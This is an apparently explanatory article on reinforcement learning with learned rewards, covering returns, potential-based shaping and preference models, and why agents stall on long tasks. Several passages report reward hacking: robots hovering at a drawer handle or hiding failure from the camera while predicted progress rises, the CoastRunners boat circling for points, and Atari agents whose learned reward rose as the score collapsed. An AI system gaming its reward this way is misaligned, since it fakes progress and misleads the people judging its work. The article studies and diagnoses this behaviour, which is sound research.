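# Long-horizon progress in reinforcement learning agents trained on learned reward functions

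## Rewards, horizons and what counts as progress

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a game, a simulator or the physical world, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. In the textbook case, a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward. For many tasks nobody can write that rule well, so researchers fit a reward function to data (people's judgements, recordings of the task, the output of a pretrained model). Agents trained on a learned reward often complete the first part of a long task and then get no further.

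Suppose a robot arm is being trained to open a drawer, using a learned reward that a model computes from camera images. After some training, the gripper moves to the handle, lines up with it and hovers there until time runs out, without opening the drawer. The reward keeps rising because each round of training brings the gripper to the handle sooner and holds it there more steadily. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of behaviour in robots whose reward model had learned only from videos of near-expert performances. The agents hovered near the target object or hid the failure from the camera, and the predicted progress went up. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which an agent gets stuck on a ladder in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

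### Return, value and advantage

We can define the basic terms with a toy version of the drawer task. It has six states, numbered 0 to 5, where a state is a description of everything that matters for what happens next. In state 0 the gripper is at rest, in 1 and 2 it is moving toward the handle, in 3 it is at the handle, in 4 the drawer is half open, and in 5 the drawer is open. (A real robot gets camera images, which may leave out part of the state.) At each step the agent takes one of two actions, advance or wait. Its policy, π, is the rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. An episode is one attempt, which here ends when the drawer is open or after 100 steps.

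Let the reward be 1 for the step that opens the drawer and 0 for every other step. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, write the quantity the agent should maximise as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

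The expected return is the average total reward over many runs of the policy, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that advances at every step opens the drawer on its fifth action, for a return of 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If it first takes ten steps without advancing, its return is 0.23.

The discount factor largely determines the horizon, the number of steps over which an action's consequences matter. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used γ = 0.99 for agents that made about fifteen decisions a second. At that setting, a reward seven seconds away keeps roughly 37% of its weight, and a reward just over a minute away keeps less than 0.01%, though many games and most household chores take longer than a minute.

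The value of a state is the return to expect from there onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t = s\right]$$

For the agent that always advances, states 0 to 4 have values of 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. At the handle (state 3), the reward is zero, and the value is 0.9 only because of the reward that can follow. Many problems with learned rewards start from confusing reward with value.

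Write Q(s, a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The advantage is the difference

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

or how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual choice. At the handle, waiting one step and then carrying on gives 0.81 against 0.9, an advantage of −0.09. Always advancing happens to be the best policy here, so these are also the optimal advantages, which compare each action with the best one available. Advancing scores zero.

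### Sparse, hand-written and learned rewards

The reward in the toy task is sparse, meaning that it is zero except at a rare event, which here is success. A sparse reward is easy to specify but hard to learn from, because an agent that acts at random may never reach it. The standard example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge. To get the first reward, a key, the agent has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) multiplies the probabilities of these events and estimates one reward in about half a million random steps. If each of N required actions has a fixed probability, the expected wait for a reward grows exponentially with N.

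A hand-written dense reward gives informative feedback at nearly every step. For the drawer it could be minus the distance from gripper to handle, plus the millimetres the drawer has moved. Yu and colleagues give the simulated walking robot of the MuJoCo benchmarks as an example: its designers pay it for staying up and for moving forward, and charge it for the effort its motors spend. Such rewards usually need exact positions and velocities, which a simulator has and a camera does not. They also need a programmer who can tell which quantities matter. (One variety, potential-based shaping, adds the change in some function of the state and leaves the best policies as they were.)

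*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which it is unclear how to write a reward in terms of a robot's sensors. A learned reward is meant for such tasks, and stands in for the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. In real use nobody has the true reward in a form a computer can evaluate, but researchers running experiments often do, such as a game's score. They hide it from the agent during training and use it afterwards to judge the result.

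### Where a learned reward comes from

Demonstration is the oldest of the three usual sources of learned rewards in deep reinforcement learning. Someone performs the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward that would make that performance optimal. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, as Yu and colleagues point out, so the algorithm needs a further principle to choose among them. Recent robotics work often uses only video of the demonstrations, without the actions. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) fits a reward for each task to 100 videos of a scripted robot arm doing it correctly, using the order of the frames to indicate progress.

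People can also compare pieces of behaviour. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues a person watched two short clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. Such a clip is a segment. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and the experiments with human raters needed between thirty minutes and five hours of their time. To turn choices into a reward function r̂, the method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices:

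$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1 to segment 2, and o and a are the observations and actions in each. This probability depends only on the difference between the two segments' total predicted rewards. It is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% when segment 1's total is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Fitting adjusts r̂ so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

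Under this formula, choices between segments of equal length cannot determine where the reward's zero lies, because adding the same constant to every step's reward leaves the comparison unchanged. Both Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to an average of zero. The choice of zero matters when an episode ends at success, because a positive constant gives the agent extra reward for each step it delays finishing.

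The newest source of rewards is a pretrained vision-language model, which takes the robot's camera frames and the text instruction and returns a score. No one has to label data for the new task, but the scores can be badly wrong. In *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave five out of five when the robot failed to open a drawer, and two out of five when it succeeded.

Whatever the source of the reward function, training has the same three steps: collecting behaviour, fitting the reward function and optimising the policy against it. When the reward function is learned from comparisons, these steps repeat in a loop. Ibarz and colleagues ran 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. After each round, they had clips of the agent's latest behaviour labelled and trained the reward function further, using 6,800 labels in all on the full schedule. These updates matter because the agent keeps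 reaching situations that the earlier data did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, their agent for Pong, the table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played the same volley over and over. Ibarz and colleagues also froze a reward function that had worked well and trained new agents on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, and they found persistent reward hacking only in these frozen runs. With videos or a pretrained model, engineers commonly fit the reward function once and leave it fixed, as Liu and colleagues and Schroeder and colleagues did. The Atari results suggest that this is riskier than continuing to update it.

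### Measuring progress

Studies of long tasks measure progress in three ways. The most fine-grained is distance covered. In simulation, Schroeder and colleagues compute true progress as a weighted sum of two distances, gripper to object and object to goal, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure how far a drawer has moved and require 54 millimetres. Distance works when the route to the goal is fairly direct, but it is of little use in a task where the agent must first move away from the exit to fetch a key.

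For those tasks, researchers count subgoals. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms and four keys, and according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player needs three of the keys and must visit at least 15 of the rooms to complete it. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports 14 rooms for its own agent and 15 for the best earlier one. The count is coarse because it doesn't distinguish an agent that circles inside one room for an hour from one that is about to leave it.

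Final success measures only whether the task was completed. Schroeder and colleagues report at least 50% success on 24 of 40 robot tasks, and Liu and colleagues rank their methods mainly by success rate. This measure is the closest to what a designer wants, but an agent that never moved scores the same zero as one that stopped a step short. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of language-model agents on long computer tasks, also gives partial credit, and its results show how much a success rate can hide. Average credit over 693 runs rose from 0.29 at thirty minutes to 0.43 at the end. Even among runs that never solved their task, every model's average was higher at three hours than at one. Many of those failures were unfinished work, but success rate alone would have made them look like stalls, stretches in which the agent acts but the task does not advance.

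A rising learned return shows that the agent is doing better under the fitted function, but it is none of these three, because the function may reward standing still. In the toy drawer example, a learned reward might give 0.2 for every step spent at the handle, because the scene resembles success, and 1 for opening the drawer. From the handle, opening the drawer at once gives a return of 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, while hovering for the rest of a long episode gives close to 2. An agent that learns well will therefore hover. Its learned return will rise as it reaches the handle faster, while its true return stays at zero.

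Luo and colleagues trained a robot policy to open the middle of several drawers, once using the learned reward model Robometer as the reward and once using the simulator's own measure of completion. Both runs started from the same policy, and Robometer's average score rose by nearly the same amount in each (0.061 and 0.056), but the outcomes differed. With the simulator's measure, success rose by 13.3 percentage points and failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer changed little. With Robometer, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 3.8 points. Because success rose in both runs, the success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. The rule in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is to log task metrics separately from the training reward.

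An agent may stop partway through a task for several reasons. The reward function may reward the wrong behavior, as in the toy example. It may be nearly right at each step, but with small errors that add up over hundreds of steps. Its input may cover too little of the task, since a single frame or a two-second segment often doesn't show whether the agent already has the key. Or the reward function may be fine but the agent unable to learn from it, because exploration never reaches the next reward or the discount factor shrinks that reward to almost nothing.

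Comparing learned and true return is a first step in telling these apart. Schroeder and colleagues plot one against the other for each task. They call a failure reward hacking when learned return is high and true return is low, and signal-limited when both are low. Most failures under GPT-5 and the Gemini models of 2025 were reward hacking, while most under their own reward model were signal-limited. Signal-limited failures are harder to diagnose, because both returns are low whether the reward is too flat to learn from or the learner explores too little. Watching the robot does not settle the cause either. In the signal-limited runs, too, the arm hovered near the object, tapped at the handle or grasped repeatedly, but the predicted progress stayed low throughout.

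## How hand-written dense rewards guide an agent, and how learned rewards compare

A hand-written dense reward uses exact positions from the simulator, which stay correct when the robot's arm blocks the camera. A reward trained on camera images has to infer those positions. Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl (2021), in *A Study on Dense and Sparse (Visual) Rewards in Robot Policy Learning*, trained simulated arms on the output of an image classifier. The agents did worst in the tasks where the arm could hide the target, because the classifier then misjudged whether the arm had reached it.

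A hand-written formula also keeps the same scale throughout an episode. If a millimetre of movement toward the handle earns 0.001 at the start, it earns 0.001 at the end, and the programmer can decide that a millimetre of drawer movement should earn ten times as much. A learned reward function has no such units. Christiano and colleagues normalised three separately fitted predictors, averaged them, and rescaled the result to a constant spread. This procedure doesn't ensure that the last tenth of a task earns as much as the first.

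The formula also works in states that nobody demonstrated. If the arm swings behind the cabinet, the formula still gives the correct distance to the handle, while a learned reward function has to extrapolate from training examples that look similar. But distance is a poor measure of progress when the route to the goal is indirect, and a programmer can turn even a good measure into a reward that makes the agent stall.

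### Paying for position or for movement

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0 and can step forward, step back or wait. Entering cell 10 ends the episode and gives a bonus of 10. Otherwise the episode ends after 100 steps. Rewards are not discounted. To guide the agent, the programmer defines progress as the cell number divided by 10.

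Suppose the reward pays the level of progress at every step before the goal. The walk to cell 9 earns 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9 = 4.5. An agent that then steps into the goal collects the bonus and ends with 14.5. An agent that stops in cell 9 collects 0.9 on each of the remaining 91 steps and ends with 86.4. (An agent that could see the clock would wait until the last step and enter the goal then, for 95.5.)

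Now suppose the reward is the change in progress, so the agent gets 0.1 for a step forward, −0.1 for a step back and nothing for waiting. The agent that stops in cell 9 gets a total of 0.9. The agent that finishes gets a total of 11, with 1 from the walk and 10 from the goal.

A careless version of the second reward adds 0.1 for each step forward but subtracts nothing for steps back. An agent can then shuttle between cells 8 and 9 and collect 0.1 on every second step. Finishing still gives more total reward with a limit of 100 steps, but not with a limit of 1,000.

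| What the reward pays, besides the bonus | Finish at once | Best loop short of the goal, 100 steps | Same, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Level of progress | 14.5 | 86.4 | 896.4 |
| Forward steps only | 11 | 5.4 | 50.4 |
| Change in progress | 11 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A larger bonus fixes the level reward only for a particular time limit, since it would have to exceed 81.9 for 100 steps and 891.9 for 1,000. Heavy discounting also works, because waiting in cell 9 forever is worth 0.9/(1 − γ), which falls below 10 once γ is under 0.91. But an agent with that discount factor gives a reward 50 steps away less than 1% of its weight, so the agent is of little use on a long task.

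Rewarding the current value of a quantity is fine when the task has no end. A walking robot should hold its speed for as long as the episode lasts, so a reward for speed at every step matches what the designer wants. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* uses a walking humanoid to compare direct shaping, which rewards the current value of a quantity, with potential-based shaping, which rewards its improvement.

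### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a programmer can add without changing the best policy. Let Φ, the potential, be any function of the state. For a step from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

and the agent trains on the true reward plus F. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

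$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum collapses, or telescopes, because the potential of each state in between appears twice with opposite signs. For example, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

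The argument holds from any state. Shaping lowers the value of state s by Φ(s), and it lowers Q(s, a) by the same Φ(s) for every action, so the advantage does not change. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, that these identities hold for every policy. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal under the true one.

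The guarantee has conditions. The shaping term must use the agent's own discount factor. The potential must be zero at the end of an episode or, if episodes never end, it must stay bounded while γ is below 1. Without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every policy reaches an end state sooner or later. And Φ may depend only on the state, so the state has to contain everything that Φ uses. Klassen describes a grid in which the agent must pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. With n flags collected, the potential is

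$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{4.5 - n}{5}\,t$$

where t estimates the number of steps a direct trip to the goal would take. This is a rough guess at minus the number of steps left. It works only because the experimenters enlarged the state to record which flags the agent already has.

The change-of-progress reward in the corridor breaks the condition on endings because progress at the goal is 1. If the programmer sets the potential to zero at every ending, the step into the goal gives a reward of 10 − 0.9 = 9.1, and finishing gives a total return of 10. Running out of time in cell 9 gives a reward of −0.9, so waiting there gives a total return of 0. These totals equal the true returns in the first row of the table. Leaving the potential in place adds the final progress to the total. This error is small here because progress can't exceed 1, however long the episode lasts.

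Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that only a difference of potentials is safe if the programmer knows nothing further about the task. The intuition for the undiscounted case is that the extra rewards around any closed loop of states must add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). The level reward gives 0.9 for waiting in cell 9, a one-step loop, and the careless reward gives 0.1 for shuttling between cells 8 and 9, a two-step loop.

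The ideal potential is the optimal value function. When it is used to shape the reward, every state has an optimal value of zero, and each action's optimal Q-value equals its optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The agent then barely needs to look ahead. Nobody has this function before solving the task, so programmers approximate it. For a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, the 1999 experiments used the negative of the number of cells to the goal, divided by 0.8.

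The theorem means that an engineer with a reliable success signal can add a learned estimate of progress as a potential, and errors in the estimate will not make hovering optimal. Those errors can still slow learning. If the estimate drops halfway through the task, the agent receives a penalty for continuing, and an agent that explores little may never discover that continuing is worth the penalty.

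The theorem is also useful only when there is a true reward to add the shaping term to. The shaping term alone gives every policy the same return, −Φ(s₀), so an agent trained on it has no basis for preferring one action to another. An engineer who has a progress estimate but no success signal must therefore break one of the theorem's conditions, for example by not setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode. The theorem's guarantee then no longer holds, and the agent is rewarded for the estimated progress of its final state even if the estimate is wrong.

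### Hand-written rewards that paid for circling

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest. (Marklund and colleagues place the circles around the goal, but the original text has the starting point.)

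Klassen reduces the case to a small undiscounted problem in which each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the programmer adds 3 for each step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives -1. Each trip forward and back then adds 1 to the total, so repeating it enough times earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the programmer also subtracts 3 for each step away from the goal, the round trip totals -2, the same as without shaping.

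The second famous case involves the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the score does not directly reward completing the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how OpenAI researchers trained an agent on this score, assuming it reflected the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

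Google DeepMind (2020) classifies the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that is not potential-based. One lap of the lagoon returns the boat to where it began, with more points than before. If each target had given points only once per race, the boat could not have kept gaining points by circling.

OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations or human feedback, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. It also warned that a neural network used to infer a reward could assign high reward to situations that match no real goal. The agent stuck on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge had a learned reward, so both kinds of reward can have the flaw of rewarding repeatable steps toward a goal. With a hand-written reward, though, a programmer can find the loop by reading the code.

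### Learned rewards against the true reward

Christiano and colleagues trained three groups of agents on the same tasks. The first learned from the true reward, the second from a reward fitted to human comparisons of clips, and the third from a reward fitted to synthetic comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Because the synthetic comparisons contain no human mistakes, the third group shows what an agent loses by learning from comparisons instead of the true reward.

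On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, though results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it was better shaped, because the fitting procedure gives positive reward to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged walker, where they beat the synthetic ones. Raters were told to prefer clips in which the Ant robot stood upright. The true reward for Ant already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. Each human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five.

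Rewarding behaviour that leads to high reward conflates reward with value, the same conflation that explains the hovering robot and the agent on the ladder. It did no harm here because most of these tasks have no finish, so a robot that is upright and moving well isn't putting anything off. The experimenters had also replaced early episode endings with penalties, so that an ending could not reveal information about the task. As a result, no agent could raise its total reward by delaying the end of an episode.

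The Atari results were more mixed. The experiments used 5,500 human comparisons per game and between 350 and 5,500 synthetic ones. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic comparisons eventually came close too, but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a good deal but never came close. Human comparisons usually worked as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse.

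Two games departed from this pattern. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the true reward when both used the same kind of learning algorithm. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. The raters preferred any progress toward passing, which made the learned reward denser than the score.

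The study also tested the method with parts removed one at a time. One version, which produced the endless volleys in Pong, used comparisons only from the start of training. It did poorly because its reward function had captured only part of the true reward. A programmed score doesn't need updating because it applies to a volley of any length.

Another test compared single frames with clips on the robot tasks. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Raters needed some time just to understand a short clip, and beyond a certain clip length, their judging time grew in proportion to that length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which this held. This made good use of the raters' time, but the choice did not depend on how long the task took.

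Mohtasib and colleagues compared rewards computed from the exact state with rewards learned from images. For the image rewards, they labelled the frames of ten demonstrations per task as success or no success and trained a classifier on them. They converted the classifier's estimated probability of success, P, into two rewards: a dense reward of 2P − 1, and a sparse reward of 0 when P was at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise. They trained agents with four learning algorithms on four tasks of at most 100 steps. On average, agents succeeded in 77% of test episodes with the exact dense reward, 63% with the exact sparse reward, 57% with the dense image reward and 50% with the sparse image reward.

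One of the four algorithms, PPO, failed nearly everywhere, which lowers these averages. Without it they are 94%, 82%, 73% and 64%. The gap also depended heavily on the task. With the DDPG algorithm, the dense image reward lowered performance by two percentage points on balancing a pendulum, where the camera shows everything that matters, and by 55 points on Reacher, where the arm could cover the target.

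More recent comparisons have mixed results. Liu and colleagues' TimeRewarder, trained on the order of video frames, beat the environment's dense reward, while Luo and colleagues' drawer policy improved less with the learned model Robometer than with the simulator's measure of completion. A benchmark's dense reward is a poor standard for comparison if it was poorly written, and there is now direct evidence on this question.

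### Reward code written by a language model

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had a model write the reward as code. Their system, RDA, takes a text instruction and a simulator. GPT-5 splits the task into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum with one term per subtask. RDA trains a policy on each candidate. GPT-5 then uses videos of the trained policies to score each subtask and explain what went wrong, and revises the best candidate's code. The cycle runs five times. The final reward is a program that reads exact simulator state, so it is closer to a hand-written reward than to a function fitted to data.

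In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. At one point the policy made the humanoid lean on the package with its torso. GPT-5 identified weak hand contact in the video and changed the reward code. The new code multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the contact of whichever hand touched it less, so that reward was zero unless both hands touched the package.

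Lee and colleagues compared RDA with the dense rewards that came with two benchmarks and with Eureka, an earlier system in which a model revises reward code using only numerical statistics. They measured success with each benchmark's own test of whether the policy reached the goal. They measured alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate how well videos of the policy followed the instruction, then rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

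| Reward | 12 tabletop tasks (ManiSkill): success | Alignment | 4 humanoid tasks (HumanoidBench): success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Benchmark's dense reward | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

On the tabletop tasks, agents trained with a sparse reward had a success rate of only 0.17, so even an imperfect dense reward helped a great deal. On the longer humanoid tasks, the benchmark's dense rewards almost failed. In the package task, the humanoid trained with the hand-written reward reached the package but didn't complete the delivery, even with exact state information. Such a reward has to balance walking, staying upright, making contact and pushing, and too much weight on any one can disrupt the others.

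The comparison somewhat favored RDA, which could train twenty candidates per tabletop task, at 50 million steps each, and start each round from the previous round's best policy. The benchmarks' hand-written rewards were used unchanged. However, the extra training explains little of the gain. In a test on package delivery and plugging in a charger, starting from the previous best policy raised Eureka's success rate only from 0.50 to 0.55. Adding video analysis raised it to 0.83, and adding subtasks raised it to 1.0. The alignment scores call for more caution, because one language model is grading another's work. Lee and colleagues still present alignment as their main contribution, since Eureka had a higher success rate than RDA on some tasks.

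RDA's code can also make an agent stall. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball consistently suppressed exploration of throws at the basket. As with the corridor's level reward, we would expect this if the robot keeps receiving the catching reward while it holds the ball. Lee and colleagues propose including the current subtask in the policy's input.

### Milestones in Craftax

Rewarding each achievement only once is another way to stop an agent from collecting reward by repeating the same actions, and the game Craftax uses this method. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built the game for research on open-ended learning and made it fast enough to use without enormous computing resources. The player gathers materials, makes tools and armour, learns spells and descends through a dungeon to a final boss on level 8. An episode can last 100,000 steps. The game has 67 achievements,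 and each one gives a reward only the first time the player unlocks it in an episode, so making a second wooden pickaxe earns nothing.

Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained an agent from scratch on this reward, using PPO and a network with memory. The agent reached a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum. It made armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought down to level 6, two levels short of the boss. PPO had failed on nearly all of the short tasks used by Mohtasib and colleagues, so an algorithm's results on one set of tasks are a poor guide to its results on another.

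Training took 20 billion steps, 400 times as many as Ibarz and colleagues' full Atari schedule. Cornelisse also measured how much of the reward an untrained agent can reach. In 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps, a randomly initialised network never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. It placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. Each achievement the agent learns can bring others within reach, so the milestones have to be close enough together for it to find the next one by chance.

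At this scale, the time needed to compute each reward also matters. Mohtasib and colleagues' image classifier added about 30 milliseconds to every step, which would add up to 19 years over twenty billion steps run one after another. Faster hardware and parallel processing would cut that sharply, but current vision-language reward models are also much larger than a 2021 image classifier. Lee and colleagues give the computation required as one reason for writing rewards as code.

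### Which tasks suit which reward

A programmed reward is the better choice when a computer can read the relevant state and someone can say what counts as getting closer to the goal. Most simulated manipulation tasks and many games meet both conditions, and engineers now write milestone rewards for language-model agents on the same principle. The code should reward changes in progress, or milestones that each count only once. For complicated movements, it may be better to let a model draft the code and check videos of the result than to rely on a programmer's first attempt.

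Learned rewards are better when people can recognise good behaviour but can't define it using the available measurements. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, and a two-legged one to run on a single leg with 800. Learned rewards also suit robots outside a simulator, which often have only cameras to observe the task. The Enduro result suggests that learned rewards could also help when a true reward exists but comes too rarely to learn from. The learned estimate can serve as the shaping potential, while the true reward still determines which policy is best.

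Few of these comparisons involve long tasks with a definite end. Mohtasib and colleagues stopped every episode at 100 steps. Most of the robots in Christiano and colleagues' study repeated a movement that a rater could judge within two seconds, and Lee and colleagues describe their tabletop tasks as short-horizon. The humanoid tasks and Craftax are longer, but their results come from programmed rewards, so they don't show how far an agent would get with a learned one.

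## Why rewards learned from short comparisons pay agents to wait

A learned reward function can reward an agent for hovering even when every rater answers sensibly. Suppose a rater compares two 25-step clips of the drawer task. The gripper is at the handle throughout the first clip and off to one side in the second. The drawer stays shut in both, so both have a true reward of zero. The rater picks the first clip anyway, because the robot looks ready to open the drawer.

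The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a rater's choice from the total reward inside each clip and has no term for what happens afterwards. If raters prefer a clip of a robot hovering at a drawer handle to a clip of it elsewhere, the formula can match their choice only if being at the handle earns reward. If they choose the first clip 95% of the time, its total has to be about 3 higher, which is 0.12 per step over a 25-step clip. Suppose they also prefer a clip in which the drawer opens to the hovering clip 95% of the time. Opening the drawer then earns about 3 more. At fifteen steps a second, the robot earns the same 3 by hovering for less than two seconds. If the episode ends when the drawer opens, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gets about 3 for opening it now and 12 for hovering indefinitely.

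The raters judged which clip was going better, but the reward function was fitted as if they had judged which clip contained more reward. Because of this reward-value conflation, the learned function rewards states that only lead to something good as if they were good in themselves.

### Three models of a choice

Whether this happens depends on how people choose between clips. Researchers have proposed three models of this choice. Each gives a clip σ a score, and the probability of choosing one clip over another depends on the difference between their scores, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

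In the standard model, which Christiano and colleagues used, the score is the partial return, or the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. The regret of an action is the return it gives up compared with the best action available, and a clip's regret is the total over its steps:

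$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here V* and Q* are the values under the best policy, and the clip with less regret has the higher score. If every action has a single possible outcome and there is no discounting, the values in the middle of the clip cancel. Regret is then V* at the start, minus the partial return, minus V* at the end.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use the bootstrapped return, which adds to the partial return the value of the state where the clip stops:

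$$\text{bootstrapped return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

In this formula V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, and it may be wrong.

The three models can each give a different result for the same pair of clips. An example uses the earlier corridor of eleven cells, but every step now gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends in cell 10. The best possible return from cell n is then −(10 − n). In clip A, the agent walks forward from cell 2 to cell 4. In clip B, it walks backward from cell 8 to cell 6.

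| Score | Clip A (2 to 4) | Clip B (8 to 6) | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | Either, 50% each |
| Minus regret | 0 | −4 | A, 98% |
| Bootstrapped return | −8 | −6 | B, 88% |

Clip A contains only good moves, while clip B contains only bad ones but ends closer to the goal. If people choose A, a reward function that takes actions as input can fit their choices by rewarding steps forward more than steps back. It has learned something close to an advantage, which has other problems but does not favour waiting. If people choose B, the reward function has to assign higher reward to the cells near the goal to fit their choices. That produces the level reward from the corridor example, under which an agent does best by waiting in cell 9.

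The bootstrapped return also separates what a person wants from what they believe. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot looking for treasure in a grid. A person who wrongly thinks the robot can leave by the left edge and reappear on the right will prefer a clip in which it heads left. An agent that knows the real layout and interprets this choice as a judgement of regret will infer that the left edge itself carries a large reward. A fit that includes V can attribute the person's mistake to V and leave the reward correct.

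### What people did in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on human choices. They built a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. The reward is 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and both end the episode. Each move subtracts 1, or 2 on brick, while a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers taught online workers the game with practice rounds, presenting the rewards as dollars, and then showed each worker 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. They discarded the data of 93 of the 143 workers because those workers had either failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

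Because the workers had learned a known reward, Knox and colleagues could calculate the true partial return and regret of every clip. They measured how well each model predicted held-out choices, using a loss where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57.

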